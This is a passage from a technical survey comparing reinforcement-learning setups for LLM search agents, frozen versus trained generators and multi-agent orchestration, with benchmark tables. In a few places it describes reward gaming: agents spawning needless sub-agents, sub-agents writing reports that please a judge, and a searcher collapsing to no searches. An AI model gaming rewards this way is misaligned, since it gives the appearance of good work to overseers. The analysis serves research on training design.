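Real networks are much more flexible than this, because the same weights can behave differently when searching and when answering. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, tested how much sharing weights between the two jobs hurts performance. They trained an 8B model to search and answer, using either one shared adapter or two separate adapters, each half the size. The shared adapter did slightly better early on, but the separate ones overtook it and kept extending their lead. They also tuned each separate adapter's learning rate individually, which may explain part of the difference.

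The argument also compares the best possible scores, not the scores that limited training will reach. With a few thousand questions, training more weights could increase overfitting. Both sides of the inequality start from the same generator and use the same reward, but in practice builders often freeze a generator much larger than any model they could afford to train.

### s3 against Search-R1

Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving the documents that Search-R1-7B found to the same frozen generators that s3 used. This separates search quality from answer-writing quality. The table shows average accuracy over six general question sets, which they measured with their text check followed by a language-model judge.

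| Frozen generator | Plain RAG | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Search-R1 scored 52.7 when it generated its own answers. On this measure, the score would have been slightly higher if an untrained 7B model had generated the answers from the documents Search-R1 retrieved.

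s3's lead is only one or two points, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Search-R1's documents did better on MuSiQue with all three generators, for example by 29.3 to 26.2 with Claude 3 Haiku. MuSiQue has the lowest scores of the six sets, so Search-R1 may be the better searcher on the hardest multi-hop questions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that training only the searcher is better than training end to end, but the two systems they compare also differ in several other ways.

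#### The search procedure

The main version of s3 gets eight passages per query, while Search-R1 gets three. When s3 also got three, it averaged 57.9 with Claude 3 Haiku, almost the same as Search-R1's 57.8. The three-passage version most like Search-R1's own loop, which drops s3's selection step and its opening search with the original question, averaged 56.9, slightly below Search-R1.

s3's lead therefore seems to come from its search procedure and not from training against a frozen generator. It is still impressive that s3 came this close after so little training. However, Jiang and colleagues don't report how an untrained searcher does in the same loop, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed.

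#### The metric

s3 trained on the same accuracy measure that Jiang and colleagues then used to compare the systems, whereas Search-R1 trained on exact match (EM). If EM is the measure, the ranking reverses. Search-R1 answering for itself scored 43.6, and s3 with the frozen 7B generator scored 17.7.

Most of this gap comes from how the answers are worded. The same frozen generator scored only 17.3 on EM with Search-R1's documents, so bad searching can't explain s3's low score. EM therefore greatly exaggerates Search-R1's advantage. The text check may be biased against Search-R1, which learned to give short answers, because longer responses have more chances to contain the reference answer. A fairer comparison would train both systems on one judge's verdicts and evaluate them with a different judge.

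#### Training questions and time

s3 trained on about 2,400 questions and Search-R1 on about 170,000. On the same five A100 processors, s3 took 114 minutes and Search-R1 about 3,780. Each of s3's steps took three times as long, but it needed only 20 steps, compared with about 2,100.

The 2,400 questions came from a filtered pool, and the 114 minutes don't include the filtering. To build the pool, a 14B generator attempted about 170,000 questions using plain RAG, about 70 times as many as s3 trained on. But about 41% of the questions passed the filter, so Jiang and colleagues could have got 2,400 by filtering only about 5,800. By that count, s3 still needed about 29 times fewer labelled questions than Search-R1.

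The comparison doesn't include a version of Search-R1 trained on the same 2,400 hard questions, so it can't show whether the saving comes from freezing the generator, choosing harder questions or stopping early.

#### Medical questions

Neither system was trained on medical questions, so Jiang and colleagues used five medical question sets to test whether the systems' search skills carry over to medicine. Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers.

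| Collection searched | Plain RAG | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.1 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia, PubMed and textbooks | 74.6 | 71.8 | 76.6 |

Claude 3 Haiku scored 65.3 with no documents and slightly lower with the Wikipedia passages Search-R1 retrieved. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that end-to-end training overfits and that searcher-only training transfers better.

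A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that an agent writing its own queries can miss passages the original question would have found, whether or not it was trained end to end. IRCoT, a prompted agent with no training, also did worse than plain RAG on the larger collection, scoring 73.8. s3's opening search protects it from such misses. Giving Search-R1 the same opening search would show how much of the gap remains.

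### Larger and interchangeable generators

AI-SearchPlanner's main result has a bigger confound, the size of its generator. Mei and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.597 over seven question sets, compared with 0.519 for Search-R1, but their frozen generator has 32 billion parameters, while Search-R1 answers with a 7B model. The 32B generator scored 0.547 with an untrained planner, so it beat Search-R1 without any reinforcement learning.

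When Mei and colleagues replaced the 32B generator with a frozen, untrained 7B model, the system scored 0.554, still 3.5 points above Search-R1. This is the fairest comparison in the paper. Nearly all of the lead comes from multi-hop questions, especially MuSiQue, where the system scored 0.320 and Search-R1 scored 0.215. Search-R1 was very slightly ahead on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

Even this comparison isn't equal. The planner was trained on a language model's judgments, including the 32B model's scores for the planner's search process, while Search-R1 was trained on EM. The system also uses two 7B models, while Search-R1 uses one.

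Oddly, s3 lost to Search-R1 on MuSiQue, while AI-SearchPlanner beat Search-R1 by ten points. One possible reason is that AI-SearchPlanner's generator also sees the planner's reasoning, so it doesn't have to work out the chain of facts again. If so, freezing the generator doesn't fully separate searching from answering.

#### Changing the generator after training

Mei and colleagues trained the planner with Qwen3-32B and then tried it with other generators, without retraining:

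| Generator | No search | Plain RAG | With the trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.275 | 0.457 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.454 | 0.539 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.615 | 0.620 | 0.648 |

The planner helped every generator, but its advantage over plain RAG fell from 9.7 points with the weakest generator to 2.8 with the strongest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.615 without searching, so it had probably learned many of the answers in training. On TriviaQA, the planner lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.903 to 0.880. Wikipedia questions are becoming a poor test of what a searcher adds to a strong model.

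s3 transferred even more evenly. It trained with Qwen2.5-14B, but its gain over plain RAG was 7.6 points with the 7B generator, 7.0 with the 14B generator and 7.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. A searcher rewarded for one generator's answers could have learned to suit that generator's peculiarities, but there is little sign of this here.

A model trained end to end can also be used later as only a searcher, paired with a different generator. With the same three generators, the documents Search-R1 retrieved improved on plain RAG by 5.5, 5.8 and 6.7 points.

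Mei and colleagues also tested the planner, which had trained only on Wikipedia, with Google on two sets of web questions. With the 32B generator, it scored 0.366 on WebShaper and 0.375 on WebWalkerQA, compared with 0.204 and 0.299 for plain RAG. With the 7B generator, it scored only slightly higher than plain RAG on WebWalkerQA, at 0.306 compared with 0.297. They didn't run an end-to-end agent on these questions. Gao and colleagues found that end-to-end agents trained on local documents also carried over well to the web, so neither approach has been shown to work better there.

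### QAgent: end-to-end training, then a frozen generator

The choice doesn't have to be exclusive. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QAgent*, trained a 3B model first end to end and then against a frozen generator. (This is an Alibaba team, separate from the s3 team.)

The first stage resembles Search-R1. The model searches and answers, and GRPO rewards it for an exactly correct answer in the right format. In the second stage, a frozen 3B model answers from the passages the agent found, and the reward is

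1 if the frozen model's answer contains the reference answer + 0.5 if the agent's own trajectory contains it

As in s3, the test for the frozen model's answer is looser than EM.

*QAgent* adds the second stage on the hypothesis that end-to-end training eventually improves reading more than searching. In a case study of Search-R1's training, both improved together during the fast early phase, but later the model gained reward mainly by making better use of what it had found. *QAgent* calls this possible reward hacking. That description is fair if the model will later search for a separate generator, but better reading is a real improvement if the model writes its own answers.

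For each question, the team gave every version of the agent the same single passage, to test reading separately. The version trained end to end answered best, and its reading got worse after the second stage. This supports the claim that the two stages reward different skills.

It would be wrong to conclude that end-to-end training improves only reading. The table shows the average share of answers that contained the reference, over five question sets, when an untrained model answered from the agent's passages:

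| Searcher | Frozen 3B generator | Frozen 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| After end-to-end training | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| After both stages | 29.2 | 31.9 |

The generators didn't change, so the gains in the second row must come from better passages. With the 7B generator, the end-to-end stage improved search more than the second stage did.

The second stage added 2.6 and 2.1 points, but the experiment doesn't show that freezing the generator caused the gains, because that stage also involved more training and a looser reward. A useful control would continue the first stage for the same number of steps, with the looser reward applied to the agent's own answers.

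The team's rerun of Search-R1 gives a rough idea of how much end-to-end training improves answering. Search-R1 scored 28.9 when it answered for itself, but its passages gave only 24.6 with an untrained 3B generator. A larger, untrained 7B generator recovered most of the loss, scoring 28.2. (The 24.6 may be slightly off, because the paper gives Search-R1 identical scores on Natural Questions and WebQuestions with the 3B generator, probably through a copying error.)

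In the s3 team's tests, by contrast, a 7B Search-R1 scored slightly worse when it wrote its own answers than when an untrained 7B model answered from the documents Search-R1 had retrieved. The scoring included a language-model judge. The value of a trained answer-writer therefore seems to depend on both the model that replaces it and how the answers are graded.

### Attempts at a controlled comparison

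Published training recipes vary so much that it is hard to tell which choices improve performance, as *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) points out. A lead of one or two points, like s3's over Search-R1, could come from these differences rather than from freezing the generator.

Park and colleagues come closest to a controlled test. They reran both systems with the same starting models, Wikipedia collection and retriever, and used EM as the reward for both. A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the answers to seven question sets:

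| Starting model | Plain RAG | Search-R1 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 55.8 | 48.8 |

Search-R1 and s3 scored the same with the older model, but Search-R1 led by seven points with the newer one. s3 was slightly ahead on the three sets of general questions, but 9 to 18 points behind on each of the multi-hop sets.

This is weaker evidence for end-to-end training than it looks, because s3 hardly learned anything in these runs. Park and colleagues trained it for 100 steps, five times as many as the s3 team, and saw no meaningful improvement in either training or test scores. The likely reason is the EM reward, which had also worked badly in the s3 team's own tests. Both systems used this reward, but it suits only the end-to-end one, which can change how it answers.

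In the first row, an s3 searcher that had barely improved in training matched a fully trained Search-R1 and beat plain RAG by 9.5 points. This again suggests that much of s3's strength comes from its search loop.

A better experiment, which none of these papers runs, would start from one model and one search loop and use a judge's verdict as the reward throughout. It would compare three setups, each trained until it stopped improving: the searcher alone, a single shared model, and a searcher and generator with separate weights.

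### When training the generator helps

The clearest evidence for training the generator comes from a simpler system that searches only once. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (Song, Long and Chang, 2026) trained a reranker, which chooses among the retrieved passages, together with an 8B generator. Both received a reward of 1 if the response contained the reference answer.

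After training, Song and colleagues put the original version of each component back to see how much it mattered. These are the averages over four question sets:

| | Original generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original reranker | 63.4 | 69.2 |
| Trained reranker | 63.4 | 70.8 |

The trained generator accounts for nearly all of the gain. The trained reranker added 1.6 points with the trained generator but didn't help the original one.

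This test puts the frozen generator at some disadvantage, because the reranker was trained with a generator that was changing and might have done better if it had been trained with the original one throughout. A reranker also has less room to improve results than a searcher, because it can only choose among passages that one query has already found.

Training only the generator, with the original reranker, gave an average of 64.4. A generator trained jointly with the reranker scored 69.2 when it was then paired with the original reranker. Song and colleagues attribute the gain to cooperation between the two components, but it is hard to see why the reranker would matter so much during training and so little afterwards. Some other difference between the two training runs may be responsible.

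Training the generator also had side effects. The system trained only on short factual questions from PopQA. On ASQA, where answers must combine several sources and cite them, its citation precision was 54.9 and its citation recall 48.9, compared with 62.1 and 66.4 for the untrained generator with ordinary retrieval. The trained generator wrote code about as well as before and answered questions about tables much better, so there was no general loss of ability.

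In multi-turn search, Park and colleagues measured the benefit of better answer training by holding the documents fixed. Their system trains one model to search and answer, with a separate reward for each. Given the documents that Search-R1 had found, it scored 41.0 on EM with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 39.6 for Search-R1. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 46.8 and 45.6. This shows that Search-R1's training doesn't fully develop the model's ability to read documents. Because both models had been trained to answer, the comparison doesn't show the full benefit over an untrained generator.

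Training more of the system can also help on the retrieval side. In *CoSearch* (2026), training a search agent together with the model that ranks its documents gave an average F1 score 2.7% higher, in relative terms, than training the agent with a fixed ranker. The gain is modest, but its direction is consistent with the optimum argument.

### Choosing between them

| Consideration | One model trained end to end | Trained searcher with a frozen generator |
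|---|---|---|
| Labelled questions | About 170,000 for Search-R1 | 2,400 for s3, from a filtered pool |
| Training time on the same hardware | About 3,780 minutes | 114 minutes, plus filtering |
| Access to the answer-writer | Needs its weights | Needs only its answers |
| Changing the generator | Possible, but wastes the training in answering | Straightforward, with no retraining |
| Running cost | One model handles every turn | Two models, but the larger one can run just once per question |
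| Answer format | The model learns it from the reward | Depends on the prompt and the generator's habits |
| Limit on quality | Training can improve reading as well as searching | The generator's reading ability is fixed, but it can be a much larger model |

Whether a separate searcher and generator take more resources to run than a single agent depends on the size of that agent. A 7B searcher with a 7B generator needs about twice the memory of a single 7B agent, and the generator has to read the passages again. A 7B searcher with a 32B generator should use less compute than a 32B agent that plans every search itself, because the smaller model does the repeated work. If the searcher and generator start from the same model, one could train the searcher as an adapter and switch it off for answering. This would avoid storing a second full model and leave the original generator unchanged.

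A frozen generator is the better-supported choice when its weights are unavailable or it is much larger than any model the builder can train. Freezing also makes sense when the same generator has to handle other tasks, since training it on short factual answers can damage skills such as citation. When data or computing time is limited, s3's results make training only the searcher a sensible first attempt, though they don't prove that s3 is efficient because its generator is frozen.

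The reward needs more care in this arrangement and should accept the generator's normal wording. Counting searches during training is also useful. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a multi-agent system whose searcher was trained on a reward for the final answer. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%, while EM fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Nearly every attempt still produced an answer, so the failure would not have been visible from the completion rate alone. AI-SearchPlanner had a milder version of the same problem when it collapsed to a single search.

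The evidence favors end-to-end training when answers must follow a strict format, or when the generator is small enough to train and reads poorly. Almost all the evidence on very long searches also comes from end-to-end training. Bathys and ASearcher learned to search over dozens of turns or more, while s3 and AI-SearchPlanner, which use frozen generators, stopped after at most four and ten turns respectively. A frozen generator might work just as well in longer searches, but the searcher would have to condense a very long history into something the generator could use.

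Park and colleagues combined the approaches in a different order from QAgent. They first trained their system to search and answer, then trained it for about 100 more steps with rewards only for answering, which raised its average EM by 0.7 points. Larger research systems have more than two parts to train, and *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes training the whole stack end to end as impractical. Most work therefore trains a single planner and connects it to tools for searching, browsing and running code.

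## Training several cooperating agents

Some researchers train more than one part of a search system. In multi-agent training, several agents divide the work on a question, each with its own instructions and view of the problem. Reinforcement learning updates at least one of them using a score for the team's result.

An agent here is a role, and the number of roles need not match the number of models. In MMOA-RAG, three roles share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts. In M-GRPO, each role has its own weights. Kimi K2.5's agent swarm trains one role and freezes the rest. One model can also play every role within a single output, as in Chain-of-Agents.

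### One score for the whole team

Suppose a main agent gives the Le Guin question to two helpers. One correctly reports that Le Guin wrote *The Dispossessed*. The other correctly reports that she earned her first degree at Radcliffe College and a master's degree at Columbia University. The main agent then answers "Columbia University". If every agent shares the score of the final answer, training discourages both helpers' work. In another attempt, a helper wrongly reports Columbia as the undergraduate college, but the main agent checks the biography and answers "Radcliffe College", so training with the shared score encourages the wrong report.

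A single agent has the same problem with its own steps, but adding agents can make it worse. Suppose the answer is right only if all n agents do their jobs, and each does so 80% of the time, independently of the others. When one agent does its job, the team succeeds with probability 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. That is 80% with two agents but only 41% with five, so most good work in the larger team scores 0. Bad work always scores 0 in this example, so good work still scores higher on average, but its advantage is about half as large with five agents as with two.

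The agents also change while they learn from each other, so a query that suits the document selector now may not suit it after more training. Researchers have tried to limit these problems by adding penalties for each role, judging each agent's work separately, and freezing some agents.

### MMOA-RAG: three roles in one model

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built MMOA-RAG around a fixed sequence:

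1. A query rewriter turns the question into one or more sub-questions.
2. A frozen retriever finds ten passages in total for them.
3. A selector lists the numbers of the passages that seem useful.
4. A generator answers the original question from the selected passages.

The rewriter, selector and generator are all the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with different prompts. The selector can output only passage numbers, the word "Document" and commas, to make its task easier to learn.

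Training starts with supervised fine-tuning for each role. The rewriter learns from an existing set of rewritten queries, and the generator learns from reference answers. For the selector, Chen and colleagues count a passage as useful if it shares any significant word with the question or the answer. This rule is so loose that any passage with the word "college" would qualify for the Le Guin question. They had tried labels from an advanced language model, but these worked less well than they expected. They rely on the next stage of training to improve the selector.

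That stage uses multi-agent PPO, which adds up PPO's clipped objective over the tokens of all three roles. The roles also share one value model. Each role's reward is

reward = F1 score of the final answer + the role's own penalty

The penalty is usually 0. The rewriter gets −0.5 if it writes more than four sub-questions, the selector gets −1 if it repeats a passage or breaks the format, and the generator gets −0.5 if its answer is too long. If the team's answer, "Radcliffe College", earns an F1 score of 1 but the selector listed one passage twice, the selector's reward is 0 while the other two roles still get 1. The penalties catch badly formed output but don't measure whether the selector chose the right passages. All three roles depend on the shared F1 score to reward good choices.

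#### Results

Chen and colleagues reran the competing methods with the same language model and the same retriever, Contriever. The table gives F1 scores. AmbigQA consists mostly of questions that one search can answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no training | 30.7 | 22.8 | 33.6 |
| Plain RAG, fine-tuned | 44.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Best competing method | 46.5 | 44.5 | 45.9 |
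| MMOA-RAG, fine-tuned only | 44.7 | 43.0 | 46.7 |
| MMOA-RAG, after joint training | 48.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 |

Joint training added 1.9 to 3.6 points. Supervised fine-tuning did much more, raising even plain RAG by 11 to 21 points.

MMOA-RAG's lead over other methods shrank when Chen and colleagues tested the trained systems with two better retrievers, BGE and E5. Its F1 advantage fell to 0.3 to 1.4 points, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA its exact match score was very slightly lower than the best competitor's. Changing the retriever raised MMOA-RAG's F1 by 4.5 to about 12 points, more than joint training had added. Training with the new retrievers from the start might have preserved more of the lead.

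#### Training or using fewer roles

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving each role out of the joint training in turn. Training all three worked best. Leaving out the selector hurt performance least, probably because the generator learned to ignore irrelevant passages. On AmbigQA, leaving out the generator hurt most. This agrees with Song and colleagues' reranking experiment, in which the trained generator accounted for nearly all the gain.

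Because the three roles share weights, leaving one out of the updates may not keep its behaviour fixed. A cleaner test removes the role from the system. These are the F1 scores for the smaller systems, before and after joint training:

| Roles | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter, selector and generator | 44.7 → 48.3 | 43.0 → 46.4 |
| Rewriter and generator | 45.0 → 47.9 | 42.9 → 46.2 |
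| Selector and generator | 43.1 → 47.1 | 42.4 → 45.3 |

The selector added less than half a point on these multi-hop sets once the other roles were trained, and about one point on AmbigQA. The rewriter added between 1.1 and 1.4 points on all three. Chen and colleagues say that the time for attempts and updates grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the selector seems to add a lot of training time for a small gain. It also shortens the text the generator reads, which may still justify using it.

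#### A fixed workflow

MMOA-RAG can't search again after reading its results, so it is not a search agent in the full sense. Its rewriter has to generate every sub-question before the system retrieves any passages.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows the limitation. The question is what the conference of the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team was called from 1988 to 1996. After joint training, the rewriter writes one query for the team's current conference and another for the "name of the conference from 1988 to 1996". The second query doesn't specify which conference, because it hasn't been identified yet. It happens to retrieve the right article, along with articles on several unrelated conferences, and the system answers correctly. Before joint training, the rewriter wrote only the first query and the system got the answer wrong. The training helped here, but an agent that could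 read the first result would have written a much better second query.

### Choosing the workflow and scoring the roles

MAO-ARAG uses a planner to choose which components handle each question. An easy question might go straight to the answer-writer, while the Le Guin question might be split up first. The reward is the answer's F1 score minus penalties for cost and bad formatting. As Chen and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning optimises the planner, which directs the other agents. This avoids dividing credit among many learners and makes MAO-ARAG resemble module-level training.

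The cost penalty encourages the planner to skip unnecessary components. MMOA-RAG has no such incentive, since it runs the whole sequence for every question and penalises the rewriter only for writing too many sub-questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work balance answer quality against cost.

OPERA gives each role a separate reward and trains the roles one at a time, so each learns alongside partners that aren't changing. But a role trained early can't adapt to what later ones learn unless the builders retrain it. Separate rewards can also conflict with the shared goal. For example, a planner could earn a good score for a sensible-looking plan that the searcher can't carry out.

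In SIRAG, a language model judge evaluates the intermediate decisions of the search-control and document-filtering agents. As with other judge-based step rewards, a good decision can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong, but the agents may learn to make decisions that the judge rates highly without making the answers better.

HARIS splits claim checking between a reasoning agent, which works out what needs checking, and a search agent, which looks for the evidence. Claims suit this division well because they often contain several facts that can be checked separately. But if the reward depends only on whether the final verdict is right, lucky guesses are a bigger problem than in ordinary question answering. With two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, and the search agent would then get credit regardless of what evidence it found.

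### Kimi K2.5: a trained orchestrator and frozen sub-agents

More recent systems let the main agent, usually called an orchestrator, create helpers called sub-agents as it works. The best-known example is the agent swarm in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters (Kimi Team, 2026).

The orchestrator has ordinary search and browsing tools, a tool that creates a sub-agent with a name and instructions, and another that gives a sub-agent a task. The orchestrator can start many sub-agents at the same time. Each works in its own context and returns a single message, so the orchestrator never has to read the pages that its sub-agents opened. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a limit of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

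The Kimi Team used reinforcement learning to train only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier checkpoints of the model, and training treats their reports as observations, much like text from a search engine. The team kept the sub-agents fixed because assigning credit would be ambiguous, since a right or wrong answer doesn't show which sub-agents did well, and because they expected training everything together to be unstable. To save computing power, they trained the orchestrator with small sub-agents first and larger ones later.

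#### Teaching an agent to delegate

The reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + quality of the final result

The first part is there because an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team call serial collapse. It then never learns when delegation would help. But the orchestrator can exploit a reward for starting sub-agents by starting many of them needlessly. The second part is meant to prevent this by rewarding subtasks that sub-agents complete, though the orchestrator could still hand out trivial ones. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result is rewarded.

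Training also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in critical steps. For each stage of the work, this counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σ over stages of (orchestrator's steps + largest number of steps by any sub-agent in that stage)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 3, 5 and 13 steps. The stage does 22 steps of work but counts as only 14 critical steps, the orchestrator's one plus the longest sub-agent's 13. If the orchestrator divided the same work evenly, with 7 steps each, the stage would count as 8. Adding a fourth sub-agent with nothing useful to do wouldn't lower the count, so the limit encourages dividing work evenly rather than just adding sub-agents. But it doesn't discourage waste, because ten more sub-agents repeating the same 7-step search would also leave the count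 at 8.

The Kimi Team train the model on tasks that one agent could hardly finish within the step limit, such as looking up many independent facts or downloading large numbers of files. They never tell the model in the training prompts to work in parallel. Both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

#### How much the swarm adds

| Test | One agent | One agent, context management | Swarm |
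|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (F1 for individual items) | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm tests | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The swarm beats the single agent by 17.8 points on BrowseComp, the gain the Kimi Team emphasise, but by only 3.5 points in a fairer comparison. In the first column, the single agent fails automatically whenever its history outgrows its context window. In the second, the software discards the history when it gets too long and lets the agent continue, a crude fix that adds 14.3 points to the single agent's score.

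The swarm also used far fewer critical steps than the agent with context management, which is good evidence that it finishes sooner. Critical steps leave out most of the sub-agents' work, though, so they don't show whether the swarm uses less compute overall. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take only 15 steps, but each sub-agent it started could take up to 100.

On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, with the largest speedup at the highest quality level. Parallel search suits this kind of task. If a question asks where each of the last 20 winners of a literary prize went to college, 20 sub-agents can look up one winner each. They would help little with the Le Guin question, because the second search depends on the result of the first.

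None of these comparisons includes the same swarm with an orchestrator that hasn't had this training, so they show what the complete system can do but not how much of it comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that outsiders can't reproduce the training from the published details. The survey also lists a successor, K2.6, with up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, but those figures describe the size of the product, not how Moonshot trained it.

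Running more sub-agents in parallel doesn't guarantee a proportional saving in time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as orchestrators and finds that Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depends on whether the orchestrator avoids duplicated work and unnecessary waiting.

#### Late feedback for the orchestrator

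Freezing the sub-agents removes the need to assign them credit, but the orchestrator's decisions are still hard to evaluate. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) points out that the orchestrator receives a subtask's outcome only when the sub-agent finishes, often after dozens of steps. The reward for the whole task comes even later, after several sub-agents have finished. The paper proposes using the sub-agents' feedback as an extra training signal for the orchestrator.

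*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) describes a similar idea for GRPO. The main agent gets one score for each subgoal and another for the whole task. The method normalises the two kinds of score separately, then combines them into an advantage for each of the main agent's steps. IGPO treats its information gains and final rewards in a similar way, but a step in Cognitive Kernel-Pro can contain a sub-agent's entire search.

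### Training the sub-agents as well

A frozen sub-agent can't get better at searching or learn what kind of report its orchestrator needs. Several groups have therefore trained both.

#### M-GRPO: separate models and a mixed reward

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained two models, one as the main agent and the other as a sub-agent that searches and reads web pages. Both started as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their method, M-GRPO, gives the main agent 0.1 for correct formatting and up to 0.9 for a correct answer. The sub-agent's reward is

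0.1 × format + 0.4 × correctness of the main agent's answer + 0.5 × a language model's rating of the sub-agent's work

Output in an invalid format gets 0 whatever its content.

If ratings run from 0 to 1, a well-formatted report on Le Guin's education with a perfect rating earns 0.6 even when the main agent misreads it. A useless report earns 0.5 when the main agent gets the answer right anyway. Hong and colleagues call the balance between the weights on the final answer and the rating crucial. With too much weight on the final answer, sub-agents lose reward for the main agent's mistakes. With too much on the rating, they may learn to write reports that score well but don't help.

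GRPO's group comparison is harder to apply when one attempt calls the sub-agent twice and another nine times. Hong and colleagues make eight attempts per question and adjust each to have exactly eight sub-agent runs, by duplicating some at random or dropping the extras. They then normalise the sub-agent's rewards over all 64 runs. This gives each attempt the same weight, but if an attempt had only one sub-agent run, that run counts eight times.

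The 64 runs may also involve different tasks. Finding the author of a famous novel is easier than finding someone's undergraduate college, so a run can get an above-average score just because its task was easier.

Hong and colleagues compared three setups on GAIA, xbench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA: a single agent, a multi-agent system in which only the main agent was trained, and one in which both agents were trained. Training both agents worked better than training only the main agent throughout the second stage of training, which used hard questions. The single agent had the lowest training rewards. The results are reported as curves without final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The multi-agent system also trained on twice as many processors as the single agent (64 versus 32).

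The frozen sub-agent in this comparison had already completed the first stage of training, which used easy questions to teach it the output format. The difference between the two multi-agent setups should therefore come mainly from better searching and reporting, not better formatting.

#### MATPO and WideSeek-R1: training both roles

Hong and colleagues argue that separate models are better because the two roles do different kinds of work, but their experiments don't test this, since no version uses one model for both roles. MATPO trains a single model in both roles. This halves the number of models to store and train, but an update that improves delegation could make searching worse, or vice versa.

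*WideSeek-R1* (2026) also trains the lead agent and its sub-agents together. It starts from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than the one behind M-GRPO, and trains it on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Half of the training questions were new and designed for broad searches, and the other half came from ASearcher. The lead agent can take 10 turns and start up to 10 sub-agents in each, and every sub-agent can take 20 turns.

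The baseline is a single agent trained on the same data with the same tools, which makes it a better comparison than an agent from another paper. But the single agent can take only 50 turns, while the sub-agents can take up to 2,000 between them. Even counting only turns that run one after another, the multi-agent team can take up to 210. These are upper limits and the averages may be much lower, but they allow the team to do much more work than the single agent, which could explain any advantage it has.

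#### LEAD-RL: a controlled test of credit

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, ran the most informative experiment on credit assignment. Their method, LEAD-RL, uses one model for the main agent and all the sub-agents. The only reward is whether the final answer is correct, and GRPO's usual formula turns that into an advantage for the team. A separate language model then labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label decides whether the sub-agent inherits the team's advantage:

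| Report | If the team's advantage is +1 | If the team's advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The method then scales these values down according to how many sub-agents in the attempt have a nonzero advantage, so that starting more sub-agents doesn't produce a larger update.

The judge receives the reference answer, the sub-agent's instructions and the results from the sub-agent's tools, but not the main agent's final response. A report can be labeled helpful without containing the answer, for example if it rules out a plausible candidate. A report that states the right answer without evidence gets only a neutral label, which discourages guessing. Any label with a confidence below 0.8 also becomes neutral.

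In the Le Guin example, the correct report that the main agent misread would get 0 instead of −1, which is better, but the sub-agent still gets no positive credit for good work in a failed attempt. If every attempt fails, the team's advantages are all zero and the labels have no effect. M-GRPO's sub-agents could still learn from such a group because their ratings are part of the reward.

Wu and colleagues compared three kinds of reinforcement learning, starting each from the same fine-tuned version of Ling-3-Flash and using the same questions. The table gives their results on BrowseComp, with the original model's for reference.

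| Training | Accuracy (%) | Critical steps per question | Helpful reports (%) | Harmful reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 251 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.5 | 403 | 27.1 | 12.9 |
| Then main agent only | 70.4 | 422 | 27.4 | 11.2 |
| Then both roles, shared credit | 71.0 | 323 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| Then both roles, LEAD-RL | 73.5 | 244 | 31.5 | 9.9 |

Training the sub-agents with shared credit was barely better than leaving them frozen, and both versions scored lower than the model they started from. Shared credit also led to fewer helpful reports and more harmful ones, as one would expect if it rewarded bad reports in successful attempts and penalised good ones in failures. LEAD-RL led to more helpful reports and fewer harmful ones. However, the reports were labelled by the same kind of judge that guided LEAD-RL's training, so the improvement may look somewhat larger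 than it is.

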